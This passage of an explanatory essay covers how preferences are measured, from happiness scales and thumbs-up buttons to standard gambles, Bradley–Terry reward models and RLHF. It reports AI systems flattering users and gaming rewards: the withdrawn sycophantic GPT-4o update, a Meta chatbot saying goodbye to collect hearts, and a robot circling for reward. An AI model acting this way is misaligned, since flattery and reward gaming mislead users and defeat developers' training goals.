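Y is ahead if "3" stands for 5, but X is ahead if it stands for 2.1. The answers are the same in every row, so we can't use them to work out which row is right. Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless for the same reason.

Physicists can lay two equal rods end to end and check that the result is twice as long as one rod, but nobody can do that with two pains. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals* describes how the psychologist S. S. Stevens got around this by defining measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects according to a rule". Ratings meet that definition, but a rule that gives higher numerals to more satisfied people guarantees only that the numerals rank people in the right order.

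Some comparisons don't depend on the size of the steps between answers. If half of one group answers 2 and half answers 3, while half of another group answers 1 and half answers 2, the first group is more satisfied on average however we space the numbers. But this assumes that everyone who gives the same answer is equally satisfied.

### Happiness scales and later behaviour

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, drop that assumption. They consider surveys that ask people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Each answer covers a range of feelings. Even if more people in group A than in group B say they are very happy, and fewer say they are not too happy, B could still be happier on average if its very happy members are ecstatic. The answers alone rule this out only in extreme cases, such as when everyone in A gives a higher answer than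 anyone in B.

Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. The shares of people giving each answer then determine each group's mean and variance. Bond and Lang show that these estimates establish which group is happier on average only if the variances are exactly equal.

To see why, suppose happiness h in a group has mean μ and variance σ². Now stretch the scale by replacing h with exp(ch), where c is a positive number. Nobody changes places, and if we stretch the thresholds too, everybody gives the same answer as before. But the group's average becomes

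$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The average now also depends on the variance. Suppose group A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and group B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. A is ahead on the original scale, but with c = 1, A's average is about 4.5 and B's is about 5.1. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, replacing h with −exp(−ch) can reverse the order instead.

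Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a bell curve or something similar. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, the results they question include the finding that marriage increases happiness.

Their argument doesn't depend on whether the stretched scale is plausible. On that scale, the step from h = 1 to h = 2 is 2.7 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks people space their answers fairly evenly will reject such a scale, but needs evidence from outside the ratings to justify this.

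Kaiser and Oswald looked for that evidence in what people do next. They used yearly surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia that question the same people repeatedly and cover 20 to 34 years. The surveys provide about 700,000 observations, one for each year a person answered. Kaiser and Oswald tested whether a person's satisfaction with her home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether she would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the next.

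For each country and each kind of exit, one statistical model used the satisfaction rating and another used a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education and number of children. The rating predicted better in 9 of the 12 cases, though mostly by a small margin. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the economic and social facts explained 8.9%. The gap was wider for job changes in the United Kingdom, at 4.4% and 2.0%. The economic and social facts predicted better for moving house in Australia and for hospital stays in two of the three countries.

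Each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount, and by somewhat more near the bottom. This pattern held when the researchers compared each person with her own average over the years, so it doesn't come merely from some people rating more strictly than others.

These results make it hard to dismiss the ratings as made-up numbers, but they are weaker evidence that each step on the scale represents an equal change in satisfaction. The straight line relates ratings to leaving, not to satisfaction itself. If people become rapidly more likely to leave as satisfaction falls, and their ratings fall just as rapidly, the line will still be straight. Each one-point drop in rating would then go with the same increase in the chance of leaving, but not with the same drop in satisfaction.

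That is enough for some purposes. If groups X and Y are two teams of employees and the straight line holds, the employer can expect to lose the same share of each, so she can treat the tie at 2 as real. A government that wants to know which of two groups is happier can't conclude from a tie that they are equally happy, because Bond and Lang's objection still applies.

### The thumbs-up button

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer form a rating scale with two points. A thumbs-up shows that the user's satisfaction was above her threshold, but not by how much. An answer that everyone finds barely good enough could therefore get 100% approval, while one that delights 80% of users and disappoints the rest would get 80%.

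Users seem to like the simplicity of thumbs up or down. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested feedback tools with 13 eBay users and found that most alternatives were less popular than thumbs. One participant complained that five stars offered "too many shades of gray". But participants disagreed about whether a thumb applied to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Some people with a serious complaint, such as harmful content, ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it.

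A thumbs-down also doesn't show what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If she had clicked thumbs-down instead, the company might have concluded that the recipe was bad. They also had a larger and a smaller AI model revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's written complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate, because another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

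Users also tend to click before they know how the advice turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. Conversations with these signs received more thumbs-ups than average. In some of them, Claude wrote the full text of users' romantic messages. A few users who sent such messages later returned to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers can't tell whether the users who clicked thumbs-up had similar regrets, because most would never report them in the same conversation.

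### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models to score well on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but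 it didn't estimate how much that data contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users couldn't be an independent check, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts clicks. OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would test for sycophancy and let expert testers' concerns block a launch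 even when the numbers looked good.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report an experiment at Meta. They trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message, and tested each version on at least a million real prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it responded to one user's gibberish by saying goodbye over and over.

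Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in one chatbot's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave.

Reactions still contain useful information. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of thumbs-ups on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Returning only measures engagement, but the link suggests that people don't click at random.

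### Who leaves feedback

Only about 0.1% of the messages in Meta's data had a heart. Every other message counted as a negative example in the training data, whether the user disliked it or never thought of reacting.

Written comments are rare too. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained feedback, some of it a single word such as "wrong". After interviewing 16 regular chatbot users, they concluded that people give little feedback partly because they find it hard to check the chatbot's answers or explain to it what they want.

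People who leave feedback differ from those who don't. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, while people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Commenters mostly wanted to help develop AI or improve its performance, and ethical concerns were their least common motive. Of the 78 people who had never used the feedback features, about a third didn't know they existed. The sample was mostly young and male and doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

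Companies also influence which feedback they get. Frik and colleagues found that 32 of 40 products with AI features asked for feedback. Those products almost always asked for complaints, but for praise less often or in less detail.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people give feedback mainly when they are very pleased or, more often, when something has gone wrong. They cite a system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of its answers were satisfactory. The 83% estimate came from an earlier version of their correction method, so it isn't independent.

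A simple calculation shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 34 click thumbs-up, 66 click thumbs-down and 900 do nothing. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, 34% of all users are satisfied. But nearly the same clicks would result if about 83% were satisfied, and 4% of satisfied users and 39% of dissatisfied users clicked.

To choose between them, a company needs to know how readily each kind of user clicks. Morandi and Viswanathan supply this as a rough assumption for each topic of conversation. They tested the method on simulated feedback, treating GPT-4's quality scores as the right answers. Their estimates of the share of satisfactory answers were off by 4 to 13 percentage points with the assumption and by 22 to 33 points without it. To check the assumption on real users, a company would have to survey the people who never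 click, some of whom wouldn't answer the survey either.

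## Prices, gambles and trade-off tasks

A user gives up nothing by clicking thumbs-up, so they can do it without thinking or just to be polite. Economists have designed questions that make people give something up, such as money or hypothetical years of life. The answers come in dollars, years or probabilities, which are easier to compare across people than a rating of "7 out of 10", although a dollar matters more to a poorer person.

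### Naming a price for a mug

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a mug is worth to Anna. If he sells it to her at whatever price she names, she'll name a low one. If he asks and sells nothing, she has no reason to think hard about her answer. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method*, introduced a procedure that avoids both problems. It goes like this:

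1. Anna names the highest price she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a random price between $0 and $10.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her. Naming $8 instead changes the outcome only when the drawn price falls between $6 and $8, and then she pays more than the mug is worth to her. Naming $4 changes it only when the price falls between $4 and $6, and then she misses the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to her. So no other answer can do better than $6, whatever price the researcher draws.

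But a wrong answer costs her very little. The drawn price falls between $6 and $8 one time in five, and she then overpays by $1 on average, so naming $8 costs her only $0.20. In general, naming b dollars instead of 6 costs her an average of

$$\frac{(b-6)^2}{20}$$

dollars. Naming $7 costs five cents, which may not be worth the effort of working out whether the mug is worth $6 or $7 to her.

The procedure also relies on people understanding it. In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested it with a card that subjects could exchange for $2. The researchers had set the card's value, so they knew the right answer. Subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell the card, and by the same reasoning they should all have named $2, but most named something else. According to Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), Cason and Plott concluded that many subjects probably mistook the procedure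 for a first-price auction, in which people trade at the price they name.

A buyer who makes this mistake names too low a price. Suppose Anna values the mug at $6 and thinks she will pay the price she names, b. She then sees a b/10 chance of gaining 6 − b dollars, so her best answer is $3. The researcher concludes that the mug is worth $3 to her, because someone who understood the rules and valued it at $3 would give the same answer.

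Bull and colleagues broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results, but when they tried closely related versions of the task, the misreading that explained the original answers didn't explain the new ones as well. Researchers therefore can't correct people's prices just by assuming that everyone who errs makes this mistake.

### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

Health economists can't sell anyone ten years without arthritis, so they ask people to imagine the trade. Many countries use the answers when they decide which treatments to pay for. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poor health usually falls in between.

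One way to measure the value of a year in a given state of health is the standard gamble, a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery with full health as the best prize and immediate death as the worst. Suppose someone is indifferent between ten years in a wheelchair and a gamble that gives ten years in full health with probability 0.75 and immediate death otherwise. A year in a wheelchair then has a value of 0.75, on a scale where death is 0 and a year in full health is 1.

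The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. If the same person is indifferent between ten years in a wheelchair and seven years in full health, the value of life in a wheelchair is 7/10, or 0.7.

The standard gamble usually gives higher values than the time trade-off, although the two methods should agree. In *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*, Lipman and Pachur (2023) gave both tasks to 167 people in the United Kingdom and found this gap for all four conditions they described. Depression, for example, was valued at 0.56 with the gamble and 0.51 with the trade-off. Participants had to click on boxes to see the details of each choice. They spent slightly longer on durations in the trade-off, and longer on health states and probabilities in the gamble. Part of the gap may therefore come from what each task leads people to look at.

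*QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) found larger gaps in a sample of 97 students. The last two columns show the values corrected for known biases.

| Health state | Trade-off | Gamble | Trade-off, corrected | Gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Worst | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Gaps of this size can change a decision. Suppose a health service can either cure someone who would otherwise live for ten years in the worst of these states, or prevent an immediate death, after which the person would live for ten years in that state. With the uncorrected trade-off values, the cure gains 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 QALYs and saving the life gains 3.9. With the gamble values, the cure gains 4.8 and saving the life gains 5.2.

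In *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities …*, Bleichrodt (2002) attributes the gap between the two methods to what each one assumes about how people answer. The time trade-off assumes that people value every year equally. If someone considers seven years in full health as good as ten years in a worse health state, the method gives that state a value of 0.7. But if she cares more about the near future, the first seven years in full health may carry 80% of the value of ten, in which case the state is worth 0.8 to her.

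The standard gamble assumes that people take probabilities at face value, but experiments show that they tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. In Bleichrodt's example, a person who answers 0.70 gives that chance a weight of only 0.55, so the true value is 0.55. People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains. This makes them reluctant to give up years or risk death, which raises the values from both methods. On this account, the gamble's errors mostly raise its values, while some of the trade-off's errors raise its values and others lower them. *Health Utility Bias*, a meta-analysis by Doctor and colleagues, suggests that the trade-off's errors may largely cancel out.

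Lipman and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how each student weighed losses, probabilities and additional years of life. After they corrected the values for all three, the remaining gaps were no longer statistically significant. But gaps of about 0.1 remained when they fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using the measurements directly. The correction also moved the values further from the official Dutch ones. For the mildest state, the Dutch value is 0.876, and the students' trade-off value fell from 0.665 to 0.492 after correction. The students were young and healthy, which may explain some of this difference, but two methods can also produce similar values that are both wrong.

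A newer review, *Do we agree on health state outcomes* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026), pooled eight comparisons between the trade-off and other direct methods, six of them with the standard gamble, and found an average difference of only 0.01. Yet nine of the twelve studies it covered reported poor or no agreement between the trade-off and the measures they compared it with. Averages can match even when the methods disagree about individual patients. If two methods give one patient values of 0.9 and 0.5 and another patient 0.5 and 0.9, each method averages 0.7, but they differ by 0.4 for each patient.

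### Hypothetical choices and real money

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options whose features, usually including price, vary. A shopper might choose between ordinary apples at $2 and organic ones at $3, then face the same choice at other prices. The researcher fits a response model, such as the Boltzmann choice rule, to estimate how much each feature matters. If the organic label adds 0.6 to an option's utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.4, the label is worth 0.6/0.4 = $1.50 to the shopper.

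Including a price also avoids the problem that choices can't separate β from the utility gap. β multiplies both the 0.6 and the 0.4, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. Still, Robinson, Spencer and colleagues note that discrete choice experiments and the time trade-off can give different health values.

Most of these experiments are hypothetical, so the shopper never has to buy the apples. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually pay, a gap known as hypothetical bias. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that stated amounts were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and estimated that stated amounts were almost double the actual ones overall.

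Averages like these may exaggerate the typical gap, because a few extreme results can raise them a lot. If four studies find a ratio of 1.3 and a fifth finds 10, the average is about 3. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that the gap was larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

Sellers also overstate their prices when the sale is hypothetical. *From Hypothetical to Real* (2025) found a persistent gap between hypothetical and actual asking prices in pawn-shop deals. The gap was smaller for things people had bought or found than for personal possessions.

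The "actual" payments in this research are also an imperfect standard. Many come from experiments, such as a classroom set up as a shop, where participants have real money to spend. Hu warned that the true gap could be larger than estimated, partly because people sometimes know they are being watched.

A popular remedy is "cheap talk", a short text before the questions explaining that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu found that it helped reduce the gap, as did asking people how certain they were of their answers and telling them that the survey would have consequences. But *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) closely examined twelve studies of cheap talk's effectiveness, and only three found that it clearly worked. A lower stated price also isn't necessarily more accurate, since the warning itself implies that people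 should name less.

### The Allais paradox

A deeper problem with the standard gamble is that it assumes the independence axiom, which many people's choices between lotteries violate, as in the Allais paradox.

| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and D over C because D's prize is five times as large and its 10% chance seems nearly the same as C's 11%. As with the dollar lotteries, the second pair is made by removing the same chance of a prize from both options in the first pair, here an 89% chance of 100 million.

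To see the contradiction, set the utility of nothing to 0 and that of 500 million to 1, and call the utility of 100 million u. If the person maximises expected utility, her two choices imply

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A over B:}\quad & u > 0.10 + 0.89u, \text{ so } u > 10/11\\
\text{D over C:}\quad & 0.10 > 0.11u, \text{ so } u < 10/11
\end{aligned}$$

The standard gamble is meant to find a number like u, the utility of a middle outcome on a scale set by the best and worst ones. For someone who makes both of Allais's choices, no such number exists. Her choice from the first pair implies that 100 million has a utility above 10/11, and her choice from the second implies that it is below 10/11. A researcher who offered her only one of the pairs would get a consistent record and have no reason to doubt the result.

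How often this happens depends on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. The pattern of A with D was about twice as common with hypothetical payoffs as with real ones. In one of these experiments, run in a laboratory with small payoffs, fewer than one in ten participants violated expected utility.

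This does little to defend the standard gamble. The paradox is most likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the best one, and researchers present the lotteries as plain probabilities. A standard gamble about a mild illness has all these features. When the risky option splits its probability evenly between the best prize and nothing, experiments often find the reverse pattern, B with C, which also violates expected utility.

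### What incentives can repair

Incentives work best against strategic answers. Suppose a city asks residents what a new park is worth to them. Those who want the park may name a huge sum if they won't be charged, and a tiny one if they will be charged whatever they name. Researchers often ask for a single yes-or-no vote at a stated cost instead. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists think this format rewards honest answers, provided that payment is compulsory and the survey has consequences. But each vote reveals little. A "yes" to a $50 tax shows only that the park is worth at least $50 to that voter.

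Real stakes can also discourage careless answers if they are large enough for people to notice, but the $0.20 at stake for a wrong price may be too small. Stakes help less when people misunderstand the rules, as with the $2 card, because someone who has misread the task may be trying hard to answer a different question.

A penalty can't create a preference that a person doesn't have. In the study by Lipman and colleagues, 29 students valued one health state below another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. The researchers suggest that people may have no precise ranking of such mild conditions. People can also put a higher price on one gamble than on another and then choose the one they priced lower, even when both answers count for real money. If Anna has never thought about what a mug is worth to her, $4 and $8 may both seem reasonable. The procedure still makes her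 name a single price, and the researcher can't tell from it whether she knew that price beforehand or settled on it because she had to answer.

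## Choosing between two options: pairwise comparison and reward models

Anna may not know whether a mug is worth $4 or $8 to her, but still know that she would rather have it than a pen. In a pairwise comparison, she only has to choose between them, without putting a number on either, so it doesn't matter whether she is a strict or generous rater. But her choice doesn't show how much more she likes the mug. Researchers have to infer that from how consistently people choose the mug, which requires a response model.

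### From Thurstone to the Bradley–Terry model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. He assumed that the same item makes a stronger impression on a person at some moments than at others, and that the person picks whichever of two items makes the stronger impression at the time. Suppose the impressions made by A and B follow independent bell curves with averages μ_A and μ_B and a standard deviation of 1. Then

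$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this variation as random error in judging fixed utilities, just as Chen and Liu do with inconsistent answers.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to calculate with. Every item has a positive strength p, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as p = eʳ turns this into a rule about scores:

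$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options with β = 1, and the scores r are the utilities. To estimate them, a researcher looks for the scores that give the highest probability to the choices people actually made. If w is the winner and l the loser of each comparison k, that probability, called the likelihood, is

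$$L(r) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{w_k} - r_{l_k})}}$$

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in 75%. Then A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. A is therefore nine times as strong as C and should beat it in 90% of comparisons. (Thurstone's model predicts 91%.) This prediction doesn't require anyone to compare A with C, so a modest number of comparisons can rank a long list of options.

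The prediction can also turn out wrong. If A beats C only 60% of the time, over enough comparisons to rule out chance, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the data. A computer will still find the best-fitting scores. With equally many comparisons of each pair, those scores predict 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, all of which are wrong. As with the stamp collector's circular choices, you can't see the poor fit from the scores alone.

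A group can produce these numbers without anyone in it being inconsistent. Imagine twenty people who always choose according to their own ranking:

| Ranking, best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Fifteen of the twenty people prefer A to B, fifteen prefer B to C, and only twelve prefer A to C. The model treats their disagreements as one person choosing inconsistently, and it can't reproduce these results.

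### How RLHF trains a reward model

A company can't collect comparisons for every answer a chatbot might give, so it trains a reward model to predict them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single score.
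3. They adjust the whole network so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 3, the network minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

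The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, because a network trained repeatedly on the same comparisons starts to memorise them.

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it. Although the network scores both recipes and poems, comparing recipes only with recipes and poems only with poems can't establish whether the best recipe is better than the best poem.

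Reward models of this kind are still used in 2026, but they are a smaller part of training than they were when ChatGPT came out. Lambert divides the training that follows a language model's initial training into three methods: showing the model example answers to imitate, fitting it to people's preferences with RLHF and related methods, and rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. He says preference training now mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

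Developers can also leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot itself until its probabilities of giving each answer fit people's choices. It still uses the Bradley–Terry model to relate those probabilities to the choices.

Other developers use a model instead of a person to judge answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model grades each answer against a list of written criteria. To train this grader, the researchers had several of the strongest available models apply the same criteria, and treated the median mark for each criterion as correct. A grader trained this way learns to match the marks of other AI models, so people's preferences affect its marks only through the choice of criteria and whatever those models have already learned about people.

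### Partial return and regret

Comparisons become harder to interpret when people judge behaviour that unfolds over time, such as a short clip of a robot at work. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip is

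$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - [\,\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\,]$$

where V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a robot starts 5 steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step until it gets there. In one clip it takes 2 steps towards the goal, and in another it takes 2 steps away from it.

| Clip | Partial return | Steps left | Best possible total | Regret |
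|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 7 | −9 | 4 |

If people judge by partial return, they should choose each clip half the time. If they judge by regret, the Boltzmann rule predicts a 98% chance that they will choose the clip that moves towards the goal.

Suppose someone clicks on that clip. Under the regret model, the click fits the true rewards, which are −1 for each step. A learner that assumes partial return would value the two clips equally under those rewards, so it has to conclude that the steps towards the goal were worth more in themselves. Another example from Knox and colleagues compares a car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would probably choose the scrape. A learner that assumes partial return would take this as evidence that scraping a wall is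 better than driving on.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when people judge by regret but the learner wrongly assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then estimates how much worse each action is than the best one available. Using these estimates as a reward still leads to the best behaviour if they are exact, which may explain why the usual assumption works as well as it does. But if small errors give a round trip a positive total reward, the robot can collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task.

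The regret and partial-return models also differ in identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data would identify the right answer. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that if people answer according to regret, unlimited comparisons determine which behaviour is best. Answers based on partial return may not. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 raises the total for every two-step clip by 4, so the ranking of those clips stays the same. But the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it for ever, because the robot now gains a point for every step.

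Gambles cause a related problem. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or take an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. If the prize were 9, the ranking would be the same, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking. Such answers give only the order of the outcomes (ordinal utilities), but decisions about risk also depend on how much better one outcome is than another (cardinal utilities).

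To test whether people actually judge by regret, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. They presented the rewards as sums of money. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

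The regret model predicted the answers slightly better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. On (geometric) average, it gave the participants' actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the partial return model. With enough data, rewards learned under either model led to nearly ideal driving, but with small datasets, those learned under the regret model did so more often.

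### Training people to fit the model

When a response model doesn't fit people's answers, researchers normally change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a study they have since revised, tried to change the answers. They used the same delivery game, randomly assigned people to conditions, and tested three methods:

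- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret while they compared clips. The researchers didn't tell them to use it. There were about 40 people in each condition.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it and received corrections. There were 10 people in each condition.
- **Rewording the question.** In place of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" There were 9 people in each condition.

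The table shows the share of answers that matched the target model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

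Showing participants the numbers had a large effect, but it isn't an option in practice, because a company that already knew the rewards wouldn't need to ask people for their preferences. Training carried over to a new game for partial return but not for regret, which participants found harder to calculate. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In another version of the game, which involved chance, the reworded questions produced no significant shift towards the models they were meant to favour.

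Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is a reasonable description of this experiment, because they had assigned the rewards themselves and could check what a learner recovered. A learner recovered better rewards from the answers of participants trained to use regret, so for them the training improved the measurement. But a closer fit to the response model does not guarantee a better reward function. Participants trained to use partial return also matched their target model more closely, yet a learner that assumed partial return did comparatively badly with their answers, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems.

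The researchers also asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial return group. In the main session, the partial return group had answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?" Many of them apparently reported the sum correctly but doubted that the path with the higher sum was better.

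Outside the laboratory, annotators aren't assigned a reward function. If a company trains them to pick the more polite answer, a model based on politeness will predict their choices well. But because the training produced that fit, it isn't evidence that people care mainly about politeness. Training can help people report views they already have, or it can create the views it is supposed to measure. A company can't tell which happened from the improved fit alone.

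The difference between the two models matters less for most chatbots, because their annotators usually compare single, complete answers, where the two largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to grow as language models learn from longer tasks, where annotators may have to compare two pieces of unfinished work.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Most preference datasets combine many people's answers, and the reward model receives no information about who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but that the reward model never receives, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the standard the annotator was applying.

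Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But B has the higher average utility, by

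$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$$

More comparisons won't help. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, everyone would give the same answers as before, but A would be better by 0.2 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The result of the vote also depends on the response model. If these people made errors at the rate the Boltzmann rule predicts for β = 1, those who weakly prefer A would often pick B by mistake, while those who strongly prefer B would almost never pick A. A would then win only 44% of the comparisons.

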